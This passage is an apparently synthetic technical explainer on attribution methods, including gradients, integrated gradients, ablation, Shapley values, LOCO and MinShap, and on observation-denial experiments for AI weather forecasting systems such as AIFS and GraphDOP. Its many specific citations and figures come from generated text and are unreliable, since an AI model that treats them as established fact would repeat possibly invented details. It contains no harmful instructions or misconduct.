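The ripple changes the forecast by at most 0.1 cartons, but the gradient ranges from −3 to 7. Around 30 °C, with a baseline of 20 °C, gradient times input can therefore range from about −30 to 70, while ablation gives between 19.8 and 20.2. Integrated gradients average out much of the ripple if the path has enough points, though *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that the method's attribution maps are often noisy too.

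The corresponding weakness of ablation is that it gives the network a combination of inputs that never occurs. Suppose yesterday and today were both 30 °C, and the baseline is 20 °C for both. Ablating today's temperature changes the input to 30 °C for yesterday and 20 °C for today. The straight path used by integrated gradients passes through 25 °C on both days, which is ordinary. When inputs rise and fall together and the baseline is realistic, this path can stay much closer to the data than removing one input at a time does.

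With yes/no inputs, however, ablation is the safer choice, as long as the combinations it creates can really occur. The integrated gradients path for a promotion on a holiday passes through half a promotion on half a holiday, and the training data contain no such week. A second network that has learned $15p^2h$ where the first has $15ph$ gives identical forecasts for every possible week, because $p$ is always 0 or 1. Ablation gives 35 for the promotion and 25 for the holiday in both networks. Integrated gradients change from 27.5 and 17.5 to 30 and 15, and gradient times input changes from 35 and 25 to 50 and 25. These differences come entirely from inputs between 0 and 1, where nothing in training determines the network's output.

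The plain gradient is computed at the actual input, but it can still depend on how the network behaves outside the data. When two inputs are always identical, the gradient measures the effect of slightly changing one while holding the other fixed, which never happens in the data.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) aims to keep the inputs used by integrated gradients realistic. It replaces the hand-picked baseline and straight line with paths from a generative model, which learns to turn samples from a reference distribution into realistic data. The learned paths only approximate the ideal ones. As with conditional replacement, the explanation depends on the generative model as well as on the network.

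### The Lorenz-63 experiment

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, which appeared in August 2026, Higgs, Jones and colleagues compare sensitivity and attribution methods on a forecasting problem with known equations. The Lorenz-63 system is a simplified model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

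Its state moves around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. Small differences in the starting point usually matter little within a lobe, but near the crossing between the lobes they can determine which way the state goes next.

The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to take in the three values and forecast them 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They then calculated the true derivatives of the forecast from the equations, without the network, and built three references from them. The derivative itself corresponds to the plain gradient, the derivative multiplied by the state corresponds to gradient times input, and the derivative averaged along a path from a baseline corresponds to integrated gradients.

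They compared seven methods with the references at 500 points: the three gradient methods, exact Shapley values, and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the forecast back through the network layer by layer. Each method belonged to the same family as one of the references.

| Agreement with a reference | Same family | Different family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores with the right sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
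| Correlation between sizes of scores | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The correlation of 0.86–0.99 excludes one version of relevance propagation that discards negative contributions. The low figures in the last column mean that a method can look badly wrong just because the reference measures something different. Part of the gap between gradient times input and integrated gradients probably comes from their baselines, which were zero for the first and the system's average state for the second. When the researchers moved the baseline for integrated gradients to the far edge of the left lobe, scores near that edge fell almost to zero and those on the right lobe grew.

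That work did not test ablation. Ablation averages the gradient between a chosen baseline and the actual input, so its results should be closest to those of the integrated-gradients family. The match would not be exact, because the equations contain the interaction terms $xz$ and $xy$.

Explanations of the network's forecasts agreed least with the physical references inside the lobes, where the forecasts were most accurate. This is probably because errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even with the wrong derivatives. For the plain gradient, the disagreement must come from the network, because the software computes the network's derivative exactly.

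In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a larger system, a simulated fluid heated from below. They trained four networks on the same simulations, and all four kept their average relative error below about 0.12 for 100 steps. They compared each network's gradients with those of the simulation, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same pattern. The average score was about 0.8 for the most accurate network, 0.5 for another, and 0.3 for the remaining two, including the second most accurate.

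Chen and colleagues also made small but finite changes to the starting conditions and reran the networks. Each network's gradients closely predicted its own response, even when that response differed from the fluid's. Ablation also reruns a network with changed inputs, so an ablation score for one of these networks could likewise describe the network accurately but be wrong about the fluid.

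## Comparison with Shapley values

Ablation measures an input's effect only while all the others are present, so the scores of two inputs can sum to more or less than their combined effect. For example, a promotion and a holiday that together raise a forecast by 45 units can have scores that sum to 60, and an advert and a display that can substitute for each other can both score zero although together they add 30. Shapley values instead average an input's effect over every possible combination of the other inputs.

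### Definition and axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game. For a forecast, the players are the inputs and the payoff $u(S)$ is the network's forecast, or the negative of its error, when it has only the inputs in subset $S$. Suppose an analyst removes all $d$ inputs and then restores them one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in $u$ when its turn comes:

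$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that the inputs in $S$, and no others, come before $i$.

If $i$ comes last, $S$ contains all the other inputs and the bracket equals $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$, the leave-one-out score. Ablation therefore computes one of the $2^{d-1}$ terms in the sum. That term's weight is $1/d$, which is $1/2$ for two inputs and $1/14$ for the 14 variables of the M5 sales data.

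Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four of these axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, the difference between having all the inputs and having none.
- *Symmetry*: two inputs that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- *Dummy*: an input that adds nothing to any subset scores zero.
- *Additivity*: the score for the sum of two payoffs is the sum of the two scores.

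Leave-one-out scores satisfy all of these except efficiency.

The axioms apply to $u$, which depends on both the network and how the analyst removes inputs. Under conditional replacement, the season could therefore receive 17 cartons of credit for a juice network's forecast without violating the dummy axiom, even though the network does not use the season as an input.

### The worked examples

The promotion and holiday network has learned $100 + 20p + 10h + 15ph$. Restoring the promotion first adds 20 units, and restoring the holiday then adds 25. In the other order, the holiday adds 10 and the promotion adds 35. The promotion's Shapley value is the average of 20 and 35, or 27.5, and the holiday's is the average of 10 and 25, or 17.5. They sum to 45, the total rise in the forecast when both are restored.

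| Input | Effect if added first | Effect if added last (ablation) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, interaction of +15 | 20 | 35 | 27.5 |
| Holiday, interaction of +15 | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Promotion, interaction of −15 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Holiday, interaction of −15 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Advert, with a display | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Display, with an advert | 30 | 0 | 15 |

In general, the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the inputs that take part in it. If $J(S)$ is the part of the output that needs every input in $S$, then

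$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{J(S)}{|S|}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{S \ni i} J(S),$$

where $a_i$ is the ablation score. In the earlier example of a network that recognises a study, the book adds 3 alone and the book, desk and lamp add another 2 together. The Shapley values are 3.67, 0.67 and 0.67, which sum to the correct total of 5. When no inputs interact, as in the juice network that adds up separate effects, the two methods agree if they use the same baseline.

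Integrated gradients also gave 27.5 for the promotion and 17.5 for the holiday, but these changed to 30 and 15 when the network had learned $15p^2h$ instead of $15ph$. Shapley values with a fixed baseline don't change, because calculating them doesn't involve running the network on intermediate inputs, such as half a promotion.

### Cost

An exact calculation of Shapley values requires $u$ for all $2^d$ subsets, while ablation requires $d+1$ runs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that calculating Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast for every model.

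Analysts usually sample random orders instead. Each order takes $d+1$ runs, as many as a complete ablation. The scores from any one order sum to exactly the right total, as Zhao and colleagues prove for their sampling method. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the analyst has sampled enough orders.

Zhao and colleagues use each random order twice, forwards and in reverse. If inputs interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse give exact Shapley values, because each input comes before its partner in one direction and after it in the other. This also holds for the squared error of a linear forecaster, since squaring a sum creates only single and pairwise terms. Interactions among three or more inputs still leave some sampling error. With 336 weather readings and 32 pairs of orders, the setting Zhao and colleagues use for their time profiles, explaining one forecast takes 21,568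 runs, compared with 337 for ablation.

Filling the gaps with random draws multiplies the computation again. Hertel and colleagues calculate that explaining one week-long electricity forecast with 2,184 input values takes 4,368,000 calls to the network, using ten orders, each in both directions, and 100 draws. This took about eight minutes on their machine. Their own network, SHAPformer, can skip missing inputs, and they divided its inputs into 13 groups. It evaluated all 8,192 subsets of these groups in 0.6 seconds, but each extra group doubles the number of subsets.

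If the analyst retrains the network for each subset of variables, computing exact Shapley values for 14 variables requires 16,384 networks, whereas LOCO requires 15. Sampling subsets can reduce this number, but Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that the number of sampled subsets must grow in proportion to the number of training examples, which could still mean thousands of refits.

### Inputs far from the training data

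Most of the subsets used to compute Shapley values also give the network more unusual inputs than a single removal does. Replacing one of 14 inputs creates 13 pairs that combine a real value with a substitute. Replacing seven creates 49, and any of these pairs could be a combination that never occurs, such as a winter temperature in July. Shapley values give equal total weight to each possible number of other missing inputs, from 0 to 13, so thirteen-fourteenths of the weight falls on comparisons in which at least one other input is missing.

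The problem is worse for long windows. Suppose all 100 daily temperatures are 30 °C and the baseline is 12 °C. Removing one day from the middle creates two jumps of 18 °C, but removing a random half of the days creates about 50, and no weather record looks like that. The SHAP value of $448,000 for the tax rate of an $8,800 house came partly from a prediction for a similarly impossible combination.

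Treating all 100 temperatures as one input prevents the jumps. Conditional replacement and training on randomly incomplete inputs also reduce the problem.

### Verdinelli and Wasserman's objections

Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that Shapley values take far more work to compute than LOCO and add little to it. They value a set of inputs by how much it reduces the squared error of the best possible forecast. Each difference in the Shapley formula is then the input's LOCO score for a forecast made from a subset of the inputs, so the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores.

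In the juice example, the temperature's LOCO score is 466 without the season and 64 with it. The season's score is 402 without the temperature and zero with it. Averaging each pair gives Shapley values of 265 for the temperature and 201 for the season. The season therefore gets 43% of the credit, even though sales depend only on the temperature.

They illustrate the effect of correlation with four cases. The target is

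$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon,$$

every input has variance 1, and the aim is to score $X_1$.

| Case | Which inputs affect the target | Relation between inputs | LOCO for $X_1$ | Shapley value for $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only $X_1$ | Independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| 2 | Only $X_1$ | Identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| 3 | All except $X_1$ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
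| 4 | All except $X_1$ | Identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

The last entry follows from the axioms. When all the inputs are identical, the target is $\gamma(d-1)X_1$ plus noise, so together the inputs explain a variance of $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to that amount, and symmetry requires them to be equal, so each input's score is $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$. The preprint gives $\gamma^2 d^2$ instead, which cannot be right. With ten inputs and $\gamma = 1$, $X_1$ would score 100, but all ten inputs together explain a variance of only 81, so the correct score is 8.1.

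The correction does not affect the main point, that $X_1$ gets positive credit in case 4 without appearing in the formula for the target. In case 2, $X_1$ is the only input that matters, but its Shapley value shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values do not solve the problem of correlation, contrary to some claims. In some of their simulations, the Shapley value moved in the opposite direction to LOCO as the correlation rose.

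But case 4 is less damaging than it looks, because if $\beta = \gamma(d-1)$, cases 2 and 4 produce exactly the same data, and no method that learns from the data could credit $X_1$ in one case but not the other. LOCO gives $X_1$ zero in case 4, but also in case 2, where $X_1$ is responsible for everything.

Imperfect correlation makes a fairer test, because it is then possible to tell from the data which input matters. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated two inputs with a correlation of 0.6, only one of which affected the target. The irrelevant input got a positive Shapley score. In theory, Shapley values give it 18% of the credit and the relevant input 82%, whereas LOCO gives them 0% and 64%. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that a score should be zero exactly when an input adds no information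 beyond the others, a criterion that LOCO meets and Shapley values do not.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also doubt that axioms for sharing a payoff suit a statistical model:

- Most subsets of the inputs forecast badly, so it is unclear why an input's contribution to them should count. A grocery chain will never forecast juice sales from the holiday flag alone.
- When inputs interact, there is no obvious reason for their importance to add up.
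- A Shapley value of 7.2 has no plain meaning, whereas a LOCO score is the rise in error when the input goes.

The last objection seems the strongest. The 15 cartons credited to the advert do not correspond to anything the chain could do, since removing the advert changes the forecast by either 0 or 30 cartons. The first objection is weaker for a chain that could lose several data feeds at once. Verdinelli and Wasserman advise against general use of Shapley values, except possibly in computer experiments where the user controls how the inputs vary. They still see value in examining smaller models, and sketch a variant of Shapley values that gives more weight to subsets of inputs that forecast well and are only weakly related to the input under study.

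### The case for sharing credit

The main argument for Shapley values is that they give credit to substitutes. An analyst who saw ablation scores of zero for the advert and the display could conclude that neither increases juice sales. Shapley values of 15 for each avoid that mistake. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) likewise gives high correlation between two variables as a case where a variable's leave-one-out score is close to zero but its Shapley value is not.

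Giving credit to a proxy can also be reasonable. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* gives an example in which the target is the product of two independent inputs, $Z$ and $W$, plus noise, and a third input, $Q$, is a proxy for $Z$. When the correlation between $Q$ and $Z$ is 0.9, the LOCO scores for $Z$, $W$ and $Q$ are 0.19, 1 and 0, and the Shapley values are 0.23, 0.635 and 0.135. $Q$ receives credit because it would help if $W$ were available and $Z$ were not, and the paper states explicitly that this is not an error. If $Z$ is the shop's own thermometer and $Q$ is one in the next town, the 0.135 reflects the value of $Q$ as a backup.

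Shapley values do not always split credit equally between redundant inputs, though. Take the network $f = wx_1 + (1-w)x_2$, where both inputs are exact copies of the target. If the analyst replaces removed inputs with their mean and measures squared error, the Shapley values are $w$ and $1-w$. They sum to 1, the loss from removing both inputs, which is an improvement on ablation scores that sum to anything from 0.5 to 13. But when $w = 3$, the Shapley values are 3 and −2, so one of two identical inputs looks valuable and the other harmful. Only conditional replacement or retraining would give each copy a value of one half.

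Shapley values are useful for dividing credit because they add up to the total effect, and splitting every interaction equally at least applies the same rule to all inputs. But the total is right only for the complete set of inputs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove that no simple explanation can stay the same for every subset of inputs and also match the model on all of them. In the promotion example, subtracting the holiday's Shapley value of 17.5 units from the forecast of 145 gives 127.5, but the network forecasts 120 without the holiday. Subtracting the ablation score of 25 gives the right answer. When both inputs are removed, the Shapley values correctly give 100, while the ablation scores give 85.

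Computing both scores can reveal more than either does alone. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends AI models for new datasets, using 1.62 million records of model performance. The paper scores the system's inputs by leave-one-out and by a Shapley-style average over subsets. A model's name and its written description each helped a good deal alone but added much less together, because they identify the model in similar ways. The Shapley scores captured this redundancy, which the leave-one-out scores obscured.

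An ablation score well below the Shapley value suggests that other inputs can substitute for the one removed, as with the advert. A score well above it suggests that the inputs reinforce each other, as with the promotion and holiday. A Shapley value of 15 alone would not reveal redundancy, because an input that simply adds 15 units gets the same score. Cai and colleagues could also have found the overlap by removing the name and description together, which takes only one more test once an analyst suspects a particular pair.

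### MinShap

Shapley values are a poor guide to which inputs to keep, because a redundant input can score well. An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which inputs can be added. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses the minimum instead of the average, so an input scores zero if it adds nothing in at least one order.

In one example, each input after the first equals the previous one plus independent noise, and the target depends directly on only the last input. The inputs could be temperatures on three successive days, and the target could be sales that respond only to the latest temperature.

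| Input | Smallest contribution | Largest contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days ago | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Yesterday | 0 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Today | 1 | 3 | 1.83 |

All three days have nonzero Shapley values, but only today's temperature has a minimum above zero and a positive LOCO score. Zheng and Raskutti prove that the minimum and the LOCO score always select the same inputs if an input that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set.

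Inputs that matter only in combination can break this condition. In Robnik-Šikonja's example, the class depends on whether an odd number of three yes/no inputs are "yes". If each is "yes" half the time, none of them is informative until the other two are known, so all three have a minimum of zero even though the model fails if any one is removed. The proof for Zheng and Raskutti's statistical version rules out such cases by assumption. MinShap and LOCO also both give identical inputs a score of zero, so a chain that dropped every input with a zero score would lose both copies of a duplicated weather feed.

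MinShap and LOCO have the same target, so in practice they differ in how they estimate it. Zheng and Raskutti tested both on four simulated problems with 20 inputs and 3,000 examples, using 50 random orders for MinShap. LOCO tended to select too many useless inputs. They also measured how much the selected inputs overlapped between simulated datasets, where 1 means perfect agreement. MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and LOCO between 0.67 and 0.74. When they ran LOCO on many random halves of the data and kept only the inputs it selected repeatedly, its stability and accuracy became similar to MinShap's on most of the problems, though it took much longer. Much of MinShap's advantage therefore seems to come from testing each input many times.

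### Choosing between the scores

A retailer's choice between the two methods often depends on which inputs it can change. If a holiday is already on the calendar and the chain is deciding whether to keep a promotion that week, the ablation score of 35 is the relevant one. The Shapley value of 27.5 also counts the promotion's effect in weeks without the holiday, even though the holiday is fixed. If the chain instead wants to divide the 45 extra units between the promotion and the holiday in a sales report, Shapley values give a defensible split, though dividing the interaction equally is a convention, not something the network has learned.

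LOCO is the appropriate method for deciding whether to pay for a data feed. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* also recommends LOCO for decisions about acquiring data, but prefers Shapley values when an analyst must divide credit among several correlated measurements of the same thing. If the chain might cancel two feeds at once, it should retrain the model without both, since neither the individual LOCO scores nor the Shapley values give the resulting rise in error.

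## Withholding observations from AI weather forecasts

Weather services were removing data to test their forecasts long before neural networks could forecast the weather. In an observing system experiment, a service withholds one class of observations, reruns months of forecasts, and compares their errors with those of a control run that used all the observations. Like LOCO, the test measures how much worse the forecasts would be without a source of data, such as a satellite instrument.

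### Rerunning the forecasts

Most weather forecasts start from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere on a grid. To produce it, a data assimilation system takes a short forecast from the previous analysis, called the background, and corrects it with the latest observations. An observing system experiment goes through this process twice:

1. Run the assimilation over several months with all the observations, and start a forecast from each analysis. This is the control.
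2. Rerun the assimilation over the same months without one class of observations. Each background now comes from an analysis that also lacked them, so the effect of the loss can build up.
3. Start forecasts from the new analyses.
4. Compare the two sets of errors for each region, variable and number of days ahead.

Healy, Bormann and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for assessing the impact of current and future components*, call this the gold standard, provided the control uses the full observing system and a state-of-the-art assimilation system. They work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs such experiments regularly.

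Withholding an observation usually has a small effect because other observations provide much of the same information. Suppose the background and every observation have independent errors of the same size. Combining the background with $n$ observations reduces the error to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ of that size. The first observation cuts the error by 29%, but removing one of ten raises it by only 4.9%. Chaos also adds noise, since tiny differences at the start of a forecast can grow into large ones. According to Healy and colleagues, adding one common type of microwave sounder to the full system reduces the error five days ahead by about 0.5%, and confirming a difference that small takes around 500 forecasts.

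The result also depends on what the forecasts are compared with, because nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere. In an earlier ECMWF experiment without any conventional data (measurements from weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft), the error of 12-hour wind forecasts rose by 40% when measured against ECMWF's operational analyses, but by only 10% against observations. For two-day forecasts, the increases were 10% and 5%. The operational analyses use the withheld data, so measuring against them favours the control forecast.

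### ECMWF's comparison of IFS and AIFS

ECMWF's *A comparison of observing system experiments with the physics based IFS* (2026), by Niels Bormann and four colleagues, applies the test to two forecasting systems. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) uses the equations of physics. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which ECMWF has used operationally since February 2025, is a neural network trained on past analyses.

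The experiments covered June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023. Bormann and colleagues withheld four classes of observations in turn:

- conventional data
- microwave radiances, the microwave radiation that satellites measure
- infrared radiances
- radio occultation data, which come from the bending of navigation-satellite signals as they pass through the atmosphere

Both systems made ten-day forecasts from the same analyses. The researchers left out the first four days of each period to let the analyses adjust, leaving about 350 starting times, two a day. Under the rule of thumb that detecting a 0.5% difference takes 500 forecasts, 350 are enough to detect a difference of about 0.6%.

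Bormann and colleagues withheld the observations from the assimilation system, not from the network. AIFS takes in complete fields of wind, temperature, humidity and other quantities, and these still had a value at every grid point. The values changed because the assimilation system computed them from only the remaining observations and the background. This is in effect conditional replacement, carried out by a physical model of the atmosphere. The experiment therefore measures how much AIFS depends on the observations through the IFS analysis, and cannot show how the network would perform with gaps in its input.

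| Region | AIFS's lead over IFS with all data, day 5 | Most damaging loss for AIFS | AIFS's losses compared with those of IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Hemisphere | About half a day | Conventional data | Somewhat larger |
| Southern Hemisphere | About a day | Microwave radiances | Larger |
| Tropics | About a day and a half | Conventional data | At least double for high-level wind |

The hemispheres in the table exclude the tropics, and the last column excludes radio occultation. Losing conventional data also degraded IFS forecasts most in the Northern Hemisphere, and losing microwave radiances degraded them most in the Southern Hemisphere, so the broad order of importance was the same for IFS and the network.

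Radio occultation data had a similar effect on both systems in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, but higher up they affected AIFS much less than the other system. These data are most informative near the top of the troposphere and in the stratosphere above it, where AIFS has few levels and its training gave errors little weight. Withholding them changed average temperatures most at heights that AIFS's input does not include. The low score therefore reflects the design of this version of AIFS, and ECMWF recommends repeating the test when a later version has more stratospheric levels.

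Outside the tropics, AIFS lost at most about six hours of skill at day 5, so its five-day forecast became about as accurate as the control's forecast for five days and six hours. AIFS therefore remained more accurate than an IFS that had all the observations. This comparison may slightly overstate AIFS's advantage, because the researchers ran IFS on a 27 km grid instead of its operational 9 km grid to save computing time.

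### Why the network lost more

ECMWF offers two explanations for the larger losses. One is that AIFS makes smaller errors of its own, so errors in the starting state account for more of the total. A short calculation shows how far this could go. Let $E$ be a system's usual error and $\delta$ the amount that a poorer starting state adds to its squared error. The relative rise in error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{E^2+\delta}-E}{E} \approx \frac{\delta}{2E^2}.$$

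If $\delta$ is the same for both systems, the one with the smaller $E$ has the larger percentage loss. AIFS's errors were mostly 10–25% lower than those of IFS at middle and upper levels of the troposphere, which would make its percentage losses 1.2 to 1.8 times as large as those of IFS. For its losses to be twice as large, its errors would have to be 29% lower. Lower model error could explain much of the difference, even in the tropics, though the experiments did not test whether $\delta$ is the same.

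The seasonal differences support this explanation. In June–August, AIFS's advantage over IFS was typically twice as large as in December–February, and its losses were also notably larger.

The other explanation is that withholding data moves the network's inputs away from its training data. ECMWF had already seen such a shift when it upgraded IFS. The new version produced more accurate analyses, but AIFS forecasts made from them were significantly worse until ECMWF fine-tuned the network on the new analyses. In the denial experiments, removing conventional data changed the analyses most. Average sea-level pressure fell by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes, parts of the lower tropical atmosphere cooled by more than 0.4 °C, and temperatures and winds varied less. Removing conventional data was also the change that most consistently hurt AIFS more than IFS.

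Bormann and colleagues suspect that the shift in inputs may be the more important cause, particularly where the analyses changed most. They suggest fine-tuning AIFS on the analyses from each denial experiment to see how much accuracy it recovers. This would resemble a warm start in LOCO, and any remaining loss of accuracy would better measure the information in the missing observations.

Results for AIFS may not hold for other networks. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave the same simulated observations to four AI weather models. Prithvi WxC and Aurora, both large general-purpose models, responded most strongly, and GraphCast responded least.

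### Gaps in the input of AI-DOP

ECMWF is also developing AI-DOP ("direct observation prediction"), which does not use the analysis. Its network, GraphDOP, takes in satellite and conventional observations and predicts future ones. Withholding a class of data from GraphDOP leaves an actual gap in its input.

*Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, 2025), a presentation that Bormann gave in June 2025, reported the first such tests. The team trained AI-DOP on observations from 2004 to 2021, then used fixed-model ablation, withholding data only when the trained network made its forecasts. The forecasts degraded much more than those of IFS, by up to about 100 times as much according to ECMWF's 2026 comparison. At that ratio, if withholding a class of observations raised the error of IFS by 2%, it could raise that of AI-DOP by 200%.

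McNally and colleagues suggest that AI-DOP relies too heavily on microwave data and that it makes poorer use of the remaining observations when some are missing. The physical equations in IFS may also make its forecasts less sensitive to missing observations. IFS probably also benefits from carrying information from earlier observations forward in its background, whereas the GraphDOP configurations that ECMWF has described start from a single 12-hour window of data.

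The comparison is rough because the two systems had different observations left to compensate for the withheld ones. AI-DOP used 17 channels from one infrared sounder, while IFS used 220 channels from each of two such sounders, plus three other sounders. AI-DOP also had no radio occultation data. The team described the tests as preliminary and expected the results to change. Training the network with data randomly missing, or fine-tuning it for the reduced set, might make it more robust.

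Networks trained on a reduced set of observations can forecast surprisingly well. Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Nature*, trained a version of GraphDOP whose only input was infrared images from two satellites that view one side of the Earth. It placed a deep low-pressure system south of Iceland quite accurately, although the images do not measure pressure. Outside the satellites' view, storms disappeared from the forecasts, which drifted towards the long-term average and had errors about as large as those from predicting that average. Lean and colleagues did not run the full network with the same data withheld, so the effect of retraining is unknown.

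Withholding observations only at inference also misses what they contribute during training. McNally and colleagues trained two versions of AI-DOP, one with data from a particular microwave sounder and one without. The version trained with the data forecast better even in a test period when the instrument supplied none. A denial experiment in that period would have given the instrument a score of zero, because there were no data from it to withhold.

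### Forecast spread in Aardvark

Denial experiments can also measure a forecast's stated uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) added random variation at two points in Aardvark Weather, another network that starts from raw observations, so that it produces many forecasts instead of one. They then split the variance of these forecasts into a part that comes from processing the observations and a part that comes from stepping the weather forward in time.

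Withholding IASI, an infrared sounder and the most influential source, raised the observation part of the variance by 66–84% over the first four days, but the total variance changed by between −3% and +4%. The observation part was only 13% of the total on the first day, so even a large rise added little, and a small fall in the other part offset some of that. Withholding weather balloons changed each part by about 1%.

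The test takes a few hours on one graphics processor, whereas a traditional experiment reruns months of assimilation. But it measures the spread of the forecasts rather than their error. If removing IASI made the forecasts much less accurate but left their total spread unchanged, they would be overconfident, and the test would not detect the loss of accuracy. The balloons' low score also reflects how Aardvark uses their data more than how useful the data are. Almeida and colleagues note that the network gives balloon data little weight, and that its forecasts are furthest behind ECMWF's for pressure and related fields, which balloon data help to determine in operational systems.

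### When removing an instrument lowers the error

In *FuXiWeather2*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the assimilation system with a neural network that corrects a six-hour forecast using new observations. They withheld data from one type of satellite instrument at a time while the system ran through repeated cycles of assimilation and forecasting. They measured the error of the resulting analyses over a year, using ECMWF's ERA5 reconstruction of past weather as the truth.

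Xu and colleagues tested two versions of the assimilation network. Radio occultation data and data from two microwave sounders on a Chinese satellite were missing from much of the training period. The researchers trained one version only on real observations, leaving the gaps. For the other, they filled the gaps with observations they simulated from ERA5.

| Training data | Effect of withholding the three types of data |
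|---|---|
| Real observations only | Small rises in error, and lower error for some variables |
| Real and simulated observations | Much larger rises, widespread for radio occultation |

Both versions used the same real observations in the tests, so the difference came from training. Xu and colleagues think that the first version had not learned to use data that were so often missing. As with a negative LOCO score, a fall in error when an input is withheld suggests that the network was using that input badly. Alternatively, the error may fall because it is measured against ERA5, which has errors of its own. An observation that moves the analysis closer to the real atmosphere can move it further from ERA5.

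The higher scores in the second version may also be wrong. The simulated observations lacked realistic errors, so training on them could have made the network rely too heavily on these instruments. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores look disproportionately high, and warn against using a neural assimilation system to judge the value of observations without fairer and more comprehensive experiments.

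### Forecast sensitivity-based observation impact

Rerunning the assimilation for every class of data takes a lot of computation, so weather services also use a gradient-based method called forecast sensitivity-based observation impact, or FSOI. It estimates how much each observation reduced or increased the error of a forecast that used all the observations.

The method compares two forecasts for the same moment. One starts from the background $x_b$, before the new observations, and the other from the analysis $x_a$, after them. If $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the forecast from starting state $x$, and $x^{\text{ref}}$ is what actually happened, the squared error is

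$$e(x) = \big(\mathcal{M}(x)-x^{\text{ref}}\big)^{\top} C\, \big(\mathcal{M}(x)-x^{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $C$ sets the weight of each variable and place. The change in error due to the observations is approximately

$$e(x_a)-e(x_b) \approx (x_a-x_b)^{\top}\Big[M_b^{\top}C\big(\mathcal{M}(x_b)-x^{\text{ref}}\big)+M_a^{\top}C\big(\mathcal{M}(x_a)-x^{\text{ref}}\big)\Big].$$

$M_b$ and $M_a$ contain the derivatives of the forecast at the two starting states. The formula multiplies how far the observations moved the starting state by how strongly the error responds to such a move. A negative result means the observations reduced the error.

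The term in brackets equals the average of the error's gradients at $x_b$ and $x_a$. FSOI is therefore a coarse version of integrated gradients for the forecast error, with the background as the baseline and gradients sampled only at the two ends of the path. The formula is exact if the forecast depends linearly on the starting state.

A physics-based system needs special code, called an adjoint model, to carry the weighted errors back to the starting state. It must then use the weights from the assimilation to trace changes in that state to individual observations. GraphDOP needs neither step, because automatic differentiation, the software routine that computes gradients during training, can compute derivatives with respect to the input observations while the network's weights stay fixed. $x_a$ is therefore the set of actual readings and $x_b$ is the network's own 12-hour forecast of them,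 so each term in the product is the score of one reading.

### What the scores show in GraphDOP

In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Patrick Laloyaux and colleagues applied FSOI to a smaller version of the network for January and February 2023. Most types of data reduced the error of 12-hour forecasts. Two channels of a microwave sounder increased it, perhaps because they mix surface and atmospheric signals that are hard for the network to separate.

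To forecast what balloons would measure at a given height, the network relied mainly on earlier balloon readings of the same quantity at the same height. For forecasts 36 hours ahead, it relied more on microwave data. Near the coast of Antarctica, where there are few balloon stations, it shifted further toward microwave data as forecasts for temperature about 1.5 km up grew longer.

| Data | Share of impact after 1 day | After 4 days |
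|---|---|---|
| Balloon temperatures at the same height | 3% | 0.5% |
| One infrared channel | 2% | 3% |
| One microwave channel | 1% | 2% |

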